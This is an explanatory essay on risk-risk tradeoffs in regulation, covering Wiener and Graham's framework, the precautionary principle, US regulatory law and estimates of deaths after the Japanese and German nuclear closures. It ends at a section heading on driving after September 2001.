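# Risk-risk tradeoffs in regulation: when precaution against one hazard increases another

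## How a precaution against one danger can raise another

A risk-risk tradeoff is a choice in which lowering one danger raises another. The term is used in the study of risk regulation, the rules governments use to limit threats to health, safety and the environment. When one pesticide is banned, farmers may switch to a substitute that is also hazardous, and police who chase a suspect may cause a crash that kills a bystander. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has worked on such cases for three decades, at first with the policy analyst John Graham. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) compares the regulating state to a physician, whose treatments are meant to heal but sometimes injure.

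### Injuries from treatment

Doctors call an injury iatrogenic when medical care caused it, rather than the disease. Drugs provoke allergic reactions, transfusions carry infections, and the estrogen prescribed to protect older women from osteoporosis and heart disease could cause cancer. The profession was slow to accept that it did harm. In 1843, when physicians rarely washed their hands before a delivery, Oliver Wendell Holmes Sr. reported that childbed fever was contagious. His colleagues were hostile, and opinion changed only decades later, after bacteriologists had identified the microbe. By 1997, a physician whom Wiener quotes could describe iatrogenic injuries as "countable, dangerous, and evaluable events".

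The most thorough count available to Wiener in 1998 was the Harvard Medical Practice Study. It reviewed more than 30,000 records from over 50 hospitals in New York State and found an injury caused by medical care in 3.7% of hospitalizations. Of those injuries, 14% were fatal, or about one death for every 200 hospital stays. Extrapolated to the whole United States, these rates give more than 1.2 million injuries and over 150,000 deaths a year. Those deaths would be about 7.5% of the national total, well above the number from car and workplace accidents combined.

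Many of the patients in the death total were old and already very ill, and might soon have died of the original disease, so a typical iatrogenic death probably takes away fewer years of life than a death on the road. Wiener (2014), in *Learning from Research about Risk Regulation*, uses a lower American figure of about 100,000, from the Institute of Medicine. But hospital studies mostly miss injuries that appear years later or happen in nursing homes or at home. The Harvard reviewers also counted only the harm from treatment, not the lives it saved, so their numbers are not a reason to avoid hospitals.

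The source of the injuries matters more for regulation than their number. According to the Harvard study, 72.3% of them did not come from physician error. Competent doctors injured patients because effective treatments have side effects, and because staff in one part of a hospital often did not know what staff in another were doing. Wiener expects the same of government, and considers good intentions necessary but not sufficient for a good rule.

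The comparison with medicine is weaker when it comes to evidence. Hospitals keep a file on each patient, and trained reviewers can usually tell from it whether the disease or the treatment caused a harm. The Harvard group regarded only 5% of its judgments about causation as close calls. Regulators lack thorough data on health and environmental quality, and they have no record of how a society would have fared without a given rule.

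### Target risk and countervailing risk

In Graham and Wiener's terms, the *target risk* is the danger that regulators want a rule to reduce, and a *countervailing risk* is a danger that the rule itself creates or increases. For example, washing spilled oil off a shore with hot water may kill marine organisms. Stripping asbestos from a building protects its occupants but may expose the contractors who do the work. Early airbags saved adults but killed some children. A rule may also reduce a danger other than its target, and this reduction is called a *co-benefit*.

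The cost of complying with a rule is different from the countervailing risks the rule creates, though writers on regulation often conflate the two. Poorer households spend less on their health and have shorter lives, so some economists convert the money that a rule takes from people into an estimate of extra deaths, which is called health-health analysis. Wiener compares this to triage in a hospital, where care for one patient uses up time and supplies that another patient needed. Countervailing risks are more like iatrogenic injury, which would occur even if medicine were free and unlimited. A rule that costs nothing, or even saves money, can still carry them. For example, energy-efficient houses may trap polluted air indoors, and immunization campaigns tend to cause some illness. Agencies have long estimated what their rules cost in dollars, and Wiener worries that an analyst who restates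 those dollars as deaths may believe the side effects are covered when nobody has looked for them.

### Weak and strong precaution

Side effects are especially hard to judge when a government acts before the evidence is complete. The *precautionary principle*, which addresses this situation, holds that uncertainty about a harm permits action against it or, in stronger versions, requires such action. The principle has no agreed text. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, mention a catalogue of 19 interpretations. They treat precaution as a matter of degree, so a rule is more precautionary the earlier it takes effect and the more tightly it restricts the suspected source of harm.

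The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The word "cost-effective" is an important qualifier. A European declaration signed at Bergen two years earlier contains almost the same sentence without it, and American negotiators insisted on adding it to the precautionary clause of the 1992 climate treaty.

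Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, calls the weak version "unobjectionable but not very helpful". Science never delivers full certainty, so regulators always decide under uncertainty, and the principle leaves open which action to take. This criticism is a little ungenerous, because the weak version does rebut the claim that a regulator must wait for proof, and how much evidence a regulator needs is an unsettled legal question. In 1980 the US Supreme Court held that the federal workplace safety agency could not regulate benzene on conjecture and first had to demonstrate a "significant risk".

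Strong versions of the precautionary principle require the proponents of a potentially harmful activity to show that it is safe, or at least acceptably safe, before it begins. The UN General Assembly adopted wording of this kind in its 1982 World Charter for Nature. Under paragraph 11, the proponents of an activity that is likely to pose a significant risk to nature must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and if the potential adverse effects are not fully understood, "the activities should not proceed". A statement from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in the United States, is also commonly cited for the strong reading.

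Official practice tends to be milder than this. The European Commission's 2000 guidance, which Wiener and Rogers regard as one of the more balanced versions, starts from the weak form. It adds that measures should be proportionate, officials should compare the costs and risks of the alternatives, including doing nothing, and research should continue after a measure is in place.

### The paradox in three steps

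The argument that a precaution can defeat its own purpose is short.

1. A precaution is itself an act, and it has effects.
2. Some of those effects are risks to health, safety or the environment.
3. So caution about one hazard can reduce safety overall.

The World Charter for Nature addresses the risk that a precaution will itself cause harm. Paragraph 13 requires that measures against natural disasters, infestations and diseases avoid harmful side effects on nature.

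The third step is arithmetic, which Wiener expressed in symbols in 2014. ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk, and ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risks. A regulator who follows an unqualified precautionary principle tries to maximize ΔTR, while one who attends to tradeoffs tries to maximize ΔTR − ΔCR. If a ban prevents 100 deaths a year but causes 130 through a substitute, it scores 100 on the first measure and −30 on the second. If the substitute causes only 5 deaths, there is still a tradeoff, but the ban saves a net 95 lives a year and is well worth having. The three steps therefore show that a precaution can do more harm than good. Whether a particular rule does so depends on the sizes of ΔTR and ΔCR, which must be estimated separately.

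The argument against the strong version of the principle does not require quantifying risks. Regulating is a human activity, so the proponents of a precautionary rule would have to show that the rule was safe before anyone could adopt it, and the principle, as Wiener and Rogers put it, "could swallow itself". Wiener adds that medicine, manufacturing and precautionary regulation all fail a test of "no harm". In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) goes further and argues that the strong version forbids every option, including inaction. A defender could answer that the burden of proof falls only on people who introduce a hazard, not on people who restrain one. This removes the contradiction, but the exemption makes sense only if restraints are generally safer than the things they restrain, and countervailing risks put that in doubt.

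In 1978 the economist Talbot Page defended precaution by comparing the two mistakes a regulator can make. A false negative clears something that later proves harmful, while a false positive restricts something that later proves harmless. Page reasoned that false negatives harm health and the environment while false positives cost only money, so regulators should lean towards restriction. Wiener and Rogers call this analysis incomplete because a mistaken restriction also forfeits any health or environmental benefits the restricted technology would have brought, and may have harmful side effects of its own. Page's asymmetry may well hold for a given chemical, but it has to be shown for each one rather than assumed.

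"Precautionary paradox" is a convenient name for the finding in the third step, but Wiener's usual terms are "risk-risk tradeoff" and "countervailing risk". When Wiener and Rogers write of "this paradox", they mean the narrower point that the strong principle blocks itself. *The Paradox of Precaution*, an economics paper, formalizes the advice to "err on the side of preservation" until better information arrives, then derives a logical contradiction from it. That result is about the consistency of a decision rule, not the effects of rules in force, which are the subject of the argument about countervailing risks.

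### How the idea developed

The idea that remedies have their own dangers is ancient. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, traces it from Odysseus, who steered between two monsters, through Hippocrates to Benjamin Franklin's advice to weigh the good and the harm of each decision. It became a topic in regulatory policy much later. Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple published *Risks of Risk Decisions* in *Science* in 1980. A year later, Lester Lave's book *The Strategy of Social Regulation* catalogued the types of tradeoff between risks and benefits and between one risk and another.

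Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* followed in 1995. It criticized the habit of considering one risk at a time, which the editors found in individuals as well as agencies, explained why the habit occurs, and proposed analytic and institutional remedies. In 1996 the legal scholar Frank Cross applied the argument specifically to precaution in a law review article, *Paradoxical Perils of the Precautionary Principle*. Wiener combined the two lines of work in a 2002 handbook chapter, *Precaution in a Multirisk World*, which he has since cited for the point that a precautionary rule may reduce its target risk and create new ones. By then the idea was also entering administrative practice. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance to federal agencies on analyzing new rules, included a section on "ancillary impacts", meaning effects on risks other than the target. Wiener (2026)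 lists more recent applications to solar geoengineering and the settlement of Mars, and a forthcoming paper with K. Arden Rowell that extends to artificial general intelligence.

### The limits that Wiener sets

Opponents of regulation can easily use such tradeoffs to argue against it, and Wiener tried to forestall this in 1998. He wrote that it was "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation had, on the whole, helped more than they had hurt. This was his judgment, not a measurement. Testing it would require modeling the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened without the rules, which is very hard. He was also cautious about his own examples, which he gave to show how common countervailing risks are and "not to vouch for the truth" of each one. He said that some claims of this kind are no doubt exaggerated.

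A rule may still be justified even when a countervailing risk is confirmed. The reduction in the target risk may often be worth the side effect, just as patients accept the side effects of a drug that works. Wiener rejects both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects" as maxims for regulators, the first because anyone who followed it strictly could do almost nothing. He also sees a case for acting early. He noted in 2014 that where the harm would be irreversible or catastrophic, waiting for more evidence may be inadequate, and so may the prospect of suing for damages afterwards.

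Conservatives and liberals both make this complaint. Conservatives tend to cite the side effects of health and environmental rules, while liberals cite dams, police practices and harsh prison sentences. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Wiener describes as the first modern environmental law in the United States, was a response to countervailing risks. Government programmes to build transport and bring electricity had done environmental damage that their planners had not weighed. "The problem is not government regulation versus markets, the problem is narrowness", Wiener wrote in 2020. By narrowness he meant the neglect of important effects other than the one a decision maker is focused on.

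## Finding the risks that a rule would raise, and why agencies miss them

Before an agency can estimate ΔCR, the increase in countervailing risks, it has to work out which risks to look for. Graham and Wiener classify these risks by whether they are of the same kind as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. These two distinctions produce a table with four cells, which Rascoff and Revesz reprinted in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002).

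| | Same kind of risk | Different kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset | Risk substitution |
| **Other people** | Risk transfer | Risk transformation |

- *Risk offset:* after a ban on cyclamates, artificial sweeteners suspected of causing cancer, consumers turned to saccharin, which tests also linked to cancer.
- *Risk substitution:* the flame retardant Tris protected children from burning pajamas but raised the same children's risk of cancer.
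- *Risk transfer:* early passenger airbags saved adults in crashes and killed some children in them.
- *Risk transformation:* the cleanup of a toxic waste site lowers the cancer risk of people who live nearby and exposes the workers to fatal accidents.

In this table, "substitution" means that one kind of danger replaces another, so the saccharin case is an offset even though saccharin was a substitute product. The kind of risk matters because a different kind of danger often belongs to a different agency, and the agency writing the rule is then likely to overlook it. Who bears the risk matters for fairness, because a rule can lower the total number of deaths and still shift some of them to people who had been safe.

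### Routes by which a rule raises risk

The table classifies side effects that somebody has already found. To find one, an analyst has to trace what would happen after the rule took effect. Rascoff and Revesz arrange the possibilities by how directly the rule leads to the harm. In the most direct cases, the required measure is itself dangerous, as Tris was. The loss of a substance's protective use is almost as direct. The preservative sodium nitrite is a carcinogen, but it also prevents botulism. Asbestos lined car brakes, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban it until an appeals court overturned the rule in 1991.

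A rule can also raise risks through how people respond to it, such as by switching to a substitute. Costly safety rules for nuclear plants could push utilities towards other dangerous ways of generating power. In 1992 an appeals court faulted federal fuel economy standards because the agency had not properly considered whether they would put drivers in smaller, less safe cars.

People may also take less care when a rule makes them feel safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers with mandatory safety equipment drove more aggressively, and that the resulting pedestrian deaths and additional crashes offset the lives saved inside cars. Economists have disputed the size of that response ever since. Another economist, W. Kip Viscusi, found a similar pattern with child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, which he thought had lulled parents into leaving medicine within reach. This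 "lulling" happens when people think a product is safer than it is, whereas Peltzman's drivers could judge their safety correctly and still speed, because better protection gives them less to lose. Rascoff and Revesz doubt the methods behind the claims about lulling.

A rule can move a hazard instead of removing it. Limits on air pollution led some factories to put their waste into water or landfills, and Congress acknowledged this when it passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a law on solid waste. One state's restrictions can push a problem into the next state. A rule can also delay a safer technology. In the United States, companies cannot sell a new drug or pesticide until an agency has reviewed it, and during the review patients and farmers keep using older products, even if the new one is safer.

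These routes translate into questions that an analyst can put to a draft rule, starting with the most direct effects.

1. What does the rule make people do, and can that act injure anyone?
2. What protection does the restricted product or activity provide now, and who would lose it?
3. What would people use or do instead, and how dangerous is it?
4. Would anyone who felt safer take less care?
5. Where would the activity, or its waste, go?
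6. Which newer products would the rule hold back, and what would stay in use in the meantime?
7. Which other risks would the rule lower?

For a ban on sodium nitrite in cured meat, an analyst who asks the second question will identify botulism immediately. Answers to the later questions depend more on predictions about behavior, so the evidence for them is usually weaker. The analyst can then place each risk in one of the four cells, which shows what expertise is missing and whose interests the agency has not yet considered.

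The seventh question responds to a criticism by Rascoff and Revesz. They argued that scholars and judges who studied risk-risk tradeoffs counted only the harmful side effects of regulation, which biased their analysis against it. Their counterexamples include limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which were meant to clean the air and also sharply reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Wiener replies that his 1995 book with Graham had already called for counting both co-benefits and harms. In *Co-benefits and regulatory impact analysis*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues found that for nearly half of major Clean Air Act rules from 1997 to 2019, the quantified benefits exceeded the costs only when co-benefits were counted.

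### How far to follow the ripples

Each side effect has further side effects, and no agency can study them all. Wiener uses the decision-theory concept of the *value of information* to determine when to stop. An agency should investigate the next effect only if the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the cost of the investigation, including the cost of delay. Wiener also states this aim as minimizing the sum of the cost of deliberating and the cost of the errors the agency makes by not deliberating.

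Suppose a ban would prevent 100 deaths a year, but there is a one in ten chance that a substitute would cause 130. A study could settle the question but would delay the ban by a year. If the agency acts at once, it saves 87 lives a year on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 30). If it waits, it gives up those 87 in the first year and then saves 90 a year on average, because it drops the ban if the substitute proves deadly. At 3 extra lives a year, it would take 29 years to make up for the lives lost during the delay, so the agency would do better to adopt the ban and study the substitute while the ban is in force. If the chance of a deadly substitute were one in two, it would take less than three years to make up for the delay.

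Wiener concedes that an agency cannot know what a study is worth without some idea of what it would find, and getting that idea takes study. The agency also cannot assume that effects shrink as they get more remote, because in a complex system a distant effect may be larger than the first one. An agency could also deliberate about how long to deliberate, then about how long to spend on that decision, and this regress has no mathematical end.

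Wiener suggests that agencies begin with a rough, low-effort estimate, investigate further where the stakes look high, and check over time whether their first estimates predicted the results of the full analysis. In a 1993 case about appliance efficiency standards, a federal appeals court similarly told the Department of Energy to weigh the cost of more testing against the importance of the disputed point and the likelihood that tests would resolve it.

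### Deaths attributed to lost income

Health-health analysis considers another indirect effect of a rule, the harm to people's health when the rule's cost lowers their incomes. Ralph Keeney estimated that every $7.25 million of regulatory cost, in 1980 dollars, may lead to one death. Rascoff and Revesz convert that to $14.7 million in 1999 dollars, close to the $15 million that Viscusi and two co-authors reached in 1999. At $15 million per death, a rule that cost $150 million would cause ten deaths, so it would do more harm than good if it saved only five lives. The argument attracted several prominent judges. Stephen Williams, of the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in a 1991 workplace safety case that "larger incomes enable people to lead safer lives".

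The causal claim is weak. Richer people are healthier on average, but the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, points out that good health may make people richer, or something else may cause both. Wiener also cites evidence that permanent and temporary changes in income have very different effects on health. A figure from comparing rich and poor households may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a rule takes a little money from each household.

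Even if the figure were right, Wiener would class these deaths under triage, not countervailing risks. Any policy that lowers incomes has this effect, including a rise in interest rates. He illustrates the difference with a morning shower, which costs time and hot water and also carries a risk of slipping in the tub. Falls and drownings in tubs killed roughly 300 Americans a year. A bather who hurries to save hot water may be more likely to fall, so a measure's cost can go down while its countervailing risk goes up.

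Rascoff and Revesz reject the separation between the health effects of lower incomes and other risk tradeoffs. Any policy can lower incomes, but they argue that this does not set the income effect apart, because many government decisions also have direct side effects on health. In their view, it is a tradeoff like the others, with a longer causal chain. They are right that generality alone proves little, but their argument does not refute the accounting reason for keeping the two apart. An agency that subtracts a rule's cost in dollars, and then subtracts the deaths it attributes to the loss of those dollars, counts the same loss twice.

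### Why agencies overlook side effects

Wiener observes that if one capable official felt all the consequences of a rule, it would be hard to explain why that person consistently favored one risk over another. Graham and Wiener therefore look for the causes in how governments divide up work, although they also blame ordinary habits of thought.

Most agencies have a single mission, and their staff get little credit for preventing harm outside it. Dudley (2023), in *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility*, calls this the "tunnel vision" of single-mission regulators. Authority is also split, with separate American agencies for workplaces, drugs, highways, aircraft, consumer products and nuclear plants, and separate laws within EPA for air, water and waste. Wiener traces part of this division to Congress, where members gain from many subcommittees to chair and initiatives to claim credit for. But he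 grants that specialists can study their own problem more deeply and at lower cost than a generalist could.

Dividing responsibility among specialized agencies can lead to further division. When an agency causes harm outside its field, legislators may set up another agency to deal with it, and the larger number of agencies makes a joint decision harder to reach. Wiener's best evidence that organization matters comes from medicine. The Harvard reviewers attributed 58% of the injuries they found to flaws or gaps in hospital procedures, and injury rates ranged from 0.2% to 7.9% of admissions across hospitals. In 1998, Wiener had no comparable study of agencies and called for one.

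Mental shortcuts also narrow attention. In psychological experiments, people care most about one threat to one identifiable victim, but the victims of a countervailing risk are usually statistical and in the future. According to Howard Margolis, whom Wiener quotes, analysts assume that the target risk is as bad as the flimsiest evidence could support, but that a countervailing risk is only as bad as hard evidence can prove. Cautious assumptions about the target risk are meant to protect the public, but they can increase total harm if they lead to a stricter rule with worse side effects.

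A regulator may also ignore side effects on purpose, because analysis takes money and time, and the target risk continues to do harm in the meantime. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended this practice in 1959, arguing that nobody can consider everything and that an agency can safely leave out important consequences because every important interest has some other agency watching over it. Wiener agrees that analysis takes money and time but does not accept that every important interest is protected. Because organizing is expensive, small groups with a lot at stake are well represented, while the general public and people with little political power often are not.

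Graham and Wiener call this last cause "omitted voice". The children killed by airbags had no say in the rule, whereas many of the adults saved by airbags had chosen not to wear a seat belt. Similarly, in the Harvard study of hospitals, injuries from treatment were more common among the elderly and the uninsured, and in hospitals in poor minority neighborhoods.

Most of these causes would lead an agency to miss good side effects as well as bad ones. An air pollution office that ignores highway deaths will miss both the road deaths its rule prevents and those it causes. Rascoff and Revesz think the bias against regulation arises later, when outsiders review the agency's work and mostly bring up harms.

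### Legal remedies in the United States

In 1995, Graham and Wiener proposed a long list of reforms, including a joint congressional committee on risk and a White House office that, like a family doctor, would refer parts of a problem to specialist agencies and watch the overall result. The government has made more modest changes: a statute on drinking water, instructions from the White House and a few court rulings.

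Before 1996, EPA ordinarily had to limit each contaminant in drinking water as strictly as was feasible, even if doing so made the water more dangerous in another way. Chlorine, for example, kills microbes but may cause cancer, and the alternatives that seem less carcinogenic also seem less effective against them. The Safe Drinking Water Act amendments of 1996 let EPA set a looser limit where the strictest one would increase other health risks, and choose standards that "minimize the overall risk of adverse health effects". The Senate passed the amendments 98 to 0. A broader bill, which would have required agencies to evaluate the "significant substitution risks" of their new rules, had passed the House in the same Congress but failed in the Senate.

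The White House has required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules since the early 1980s, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of its budget office, reviews their analyses. Ronald Reagan's executive order did not list countervailing risks, but in Executive Order 12866 of 1993, Bill Clinton told agencies to include a rule's adverse effects on health, safety and the natural environment in the comparison. Wiener, then on the staff of the Council of Economic Advisers, helped draft that provision.

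OIRA is well placed to catch risks that a single agency misses, because it sees rules from across the government. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, argues that such bodies should reconcile tradeoffs between agencies, return proposals that would not improve public well-being, and prompt action on rare catastrophic risks that agencies neglect. Critics doubt that the office is neutral. Rascoff and Revesz mention a former deputy head of OIRA who described its starting point as a "rebuttable presumption against regulation", and they expect an office with that presumption to look harder for harms than for co-benefits.

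Circular A-4, the budget office's guidance on these analyses, has changed twice in recent years. Under the 2003 text, agencies are to consider both important co-benefits and important countervailing risks, giving priority to effects large enough to change the ranking of the main options, which is close to Wiener's stopping rule. The Biden administration issued a revision on November 9, 2023, to bring in newer economic and scientific methods (Edwards, 2024, *OMB's OIRA Issues Revised Guidance on Regulatory Analysis*). Dudley had objected that the draft encouraged agencies to override state governments and people's own choices, with too little humility about what federal rules can achieve.

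The revision lasted about 15 months. In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. The office did so on February 12, according to a White House list of its memoranda. The list shows no later memorandum on the circular through June 2026. The requirement to analyze major rules remains in place. In October 2026, Leiserson's *Reforming regulation* proposed exempting tax and benefit rules from this requirement, arguing that they exist to move money between people and that cost-benefit analysis counts such transfers as having zero net benefit.

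The 2003 text therefore applies again, but two other policies work against it. Executive Order 14192 also tells agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to bring the total added cost of their rules for fiscal year 2025 well below zero. Repealing a rule can raise a risk, but the harm that the rule was preventing does not count against the limit, which covers only costs.

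Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 EPA announced it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other methods. EPA said its earlier figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted. It still estimates how much pollution a rule would prevent and still gives the rule's costs in dollars, but readers can no longer see directly whether the health gains outweigh those costs.

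Judges have disagreed for decades about whether an agency must consider side effects. In 1973 Judge Harold Leventhal held that EPA had to consider the "counter-productive environmental effects" of certain air pollution standards. Two years later, Shell objected that a ban on its pesticides aldrin and dieldrin would lead farmers to use heptachlor, which it said posed the same cancer risk. Leventhal answered that no law required the agency to address every hazard at once.

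The clearest ruling that an agency must look for the risks its rule would raise came in 1999, in *American Trucking Associations v. EPA*. EPA had tightened its limit on ground-level ozone, a pollutant that damages the lungs. The challengers pointed out that ozone also screens out some ultraviolet light, so reducing it could cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The Clean Air Act required EPA to base the limit on "all identifiable effects" of the pollutant. EPA read this to cover only the harm ozone does as a pollutant, not any benefit from it. Judge Williams found it "bizarre" that a law meant to improve health would confine the agency to "only one half of a substance's health effects", and the court sent the matter back to EPA.

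The same court refused to let EPA weigh the cost of the limit, because earlier rulings on the Clean Air Act had forbidden it. Air quality law thus makes the same distinction Wiener does between a rule's cost and the harm it causes. If judges counted deaths from lost income as health effects, the ban on considering costs would have little force.

EPA did not appeal the ultraviolet part of the ruling. The outgoing Clinton administration signed a proposed response in early 2001, and the Bush administration released a similar one that November. Both kept the stricter limit. In the November document, EPA judged the possible harm to skin and eyes negligible compared with the benefits for breathing. Randall Lutter, whose studies the challengers had relied on in court, disagreed. He and Howard Gruenspecht complained that EPA had not updated its risk estimates in the twenty months after the ruling.

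## Cases in which people turned to a more dangerous alternative

When a rule takes away one option, people use another, which may be more dangerous. Researchers have tried to count the resulting deaths among people who lost nuclear electricity, travelers who drove instead of flying, and buyers of smaller cars. Death certificates don't record such causes, so researchers have to compare what happened with their estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Some of the best-known figures have since shrunk or changed sign.

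### Electricity prices and winter deaths in Japan

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. By May 2012 Japan had taken all its reactors offline, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity. Power companies burned more fossil fuel and raised their prices, and the government urged everyone to use less power.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied the electricity price increases that followed Japan's shutdown of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. They compared regions, since prices rose more in those that had depended more on nuclear power. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in large cities that held 28% of the population,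 or roughly 1,100 a year when scaled up to the whole country.

The 2019 paper concluded that the closures had contributed to more deaths than the accident. Radiation has killed few people so far, if any, and most of the accident's known victims were old or sick people who died during or after the evacuation. The comparison therefore depends on how many of those deaths one attributes to the accident. To judge the closures, one should instead compare the deaths from cold with the expected deaths from future accidents, because shutting the other reactors could prevent only those. The economists published the study in 2021 under a more neutral title, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*.

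The closures may have caused only part of the price increase. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) attributes about 45% of it to changes in the basic tariff. The rest came from imported fuel costs and a renewable energy surcharge, and He and Tanaka think the accident had little influence on either. If they are right, an estimate that attributes the whole increase to the closures is too high.

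### Energy saving and summer deaths in Japan

He and Tanaka think the government's campaigns to save electricity changed behavior much more than prices did. Each summer the government set a savings target for each region, from zero in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, to 15% around Tokyo in 2011. Officials asked households to use fans instead of air conditioners, or to set the air conditioner no lower than 28°C. Households didn't have to comply, but many did. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average thermostat setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

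The two economists compared monthly deaths in 44 of Japan's 47 prefectures from 2008 to 2015, leaving out the three that the disaster hit hardest. They estimated how much an additional hot day raised the death rate, and whether the increase was larger where the savings target was higher. The targets depended mainly on how much nuclear power a region had used before the accident, which had little to do with its climate or its residents' health. They estimated each target's effect relative to a target of zero in the same region.

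At the average target of 8.2%, the added mortality from a day with a mean temperature above 30°C rose from 0.09 to 0.25 per 100,000 people. Over a year, this and smaller effects at other temperatures add up to about 7,710 early deaths, or 0.7% of all deaths in Japan. The estimate covers only people over 65, because the effects on younger people were close to zero. About 60% of the deaths occurred in summer. Japan has few days above 30°C, so most of the summer total comes from the roughly 55 days a year with a mean between 25°C and 30°C. Sampling error alone makes the effect of those days on older people uncertain by about a quarter in either direction.

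Several checks support the view that the summer effect is real. Before the accident, heat was no deadlier in the regions that would later have high targets than in other regions. Ambulance calls for heatstroke rose with the targets, while the number of doctors and the level of air pollution did not change measurably. When the economists randomly shuffled the targets 1,000 times, about 99% of the shuffles produced a smaller effect than the real data.

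The estimate of winter deaths is less convincing. The economists also applied each summer target to the following winter, although winter electricity use fell by less than 1% after the accident, or about 6% below what they predicted it would have been without the accident. They allowed for deaths that heat or cold had brought forward by up to two months, but not by longer, so someone who would otherwise have died the next spring counts as a full death.

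It is also unclear what would have happened without the campaigns. They were meant to prevent blackouts, and *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*, a study of the savings effort, credits them with preventing large ones after the first weeks. A blackout during a heat wave turns off every air conditioner at once. With the reactors shut, the campaigns may therefore have saved lives on balance, though He and Tanaka say they could not measure this benefit. The 7,710 deaths can be attributed to the closures, rather than the campaigns, only to the extent that the reactors could have kept running.

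The two Japanese estimates differ by a factor of seven but are compatible. According to He and Tanaka, higher prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in summer electricity use, so a study of prices would miss most of the change in behavior. Adding the two totals would count some people twice, because the larger one already includes those who saved electricity because it cost more.

### Coal smoke after the German closures

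In early 2011, Germany had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. The government shut eight of the older ones within months of the Fukushima accident and the rest in stages, with the last three closing in April 2023. Coal plants replaced much of the lost output, exposing people who breathed their smoke to a different danger from the one the closures removed. Graham and Wiener class this as risk transformation in their table.

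Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effect of the nuclear closures from hourly records for 2010 to 2017. They trained a machine learning model to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices and other conditions, then ran it with and without the closures. In the model, coal power and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and German power plants emitted about 12% more of three harmful air pollutants. Using published estimates of the damage done by large European coal plants, they calculated about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the deaths.

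Newspapers and advocates often repeat the figure of 1,100, but other estimates are lower. In the same paper, Jarvis and colleagues tried a second method, based on readings from pollution monitors near the plants, and got $4.3 billion a year in mortality damage, or about 540 deaths at the value they placed on a life. They preferred the first method because it covered more pollutants and better accounted for how far smoke travels. In the published version (Jarvis et al. 2022), which uses data through 2019, the total cost is €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

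A more recent reassessment also produced a lower figure. In *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimate that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths in total by keeping its reactors, an average of fewer than 500 a year from 2011 to 2023. They call the policy "misguided", so the lower figure is unlikely to reflect a bias in favor of the closures.

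All these numbers depend on what Germany would otherwise have done. Around 2000, Gerhard Schröder's government had agreed with the industry to close every reactor by about 2022, and *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* describes how the law fixed their remaining lifetimes. Angela Merkel's government extended those lifetimes into the 2030s, then reversed the extension after Fukushima. Every closure counts as an effect of the 2011 decision if the baseline is the extension, but if the baseline is the older law, the decision mainly brought some closures forward and fewer deaths can be attributed to it.

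*External costs of electricity generation in 27 European countries from 2010–2030* presents Germany as largely replacing its lost nuclear and coal capacity with renewables, and so reducing the damage from its electricity. This is compatible with the findings on deaths, because the same wind and solar plants could have replaced more coal if the reactors had stayed open. It would weaken those findings only if the closures themselves had caused Germany to build renewables faster. Jarvis and colleagues tested this possibility by assuming that the closures had led to an additional 30 terawatt-hours of renewable power a year by 2020, which reduced the estimated annual cost of the closures only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Both figures come from a model, and *Nuclear phase-out* notes that research on the German case relies mainly on simulations.

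The closures also lowered the risk of a nuclear accident. Jarvis and colleagues valued this benefit and the savings on waste storage at $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion on very pessimistic assumptions. They also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to break even. If the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later, the closures cost about $250 billion over 21 years. An accident on the scale of Fukushima might cost $750 billion, so its probability over that period would have to be about one in three.

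With the published range of €3 billion to €8 billion, the same arithmetic gives a probability of roughly 10% to 25%. Running 17 reactors for ten more years would add 170 reactor-years of operation. The world had accumulated about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011, with two accidents on this scale, and at that rate the chance of one in 170 reactor-years would be about 2%. The closures still look like a mistake on average, though by a smaller margin than in the working paper. Someone especially averse to catastrophes could accept a known loss of life each year to remove that 2% chance.

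### Driving after September 2001

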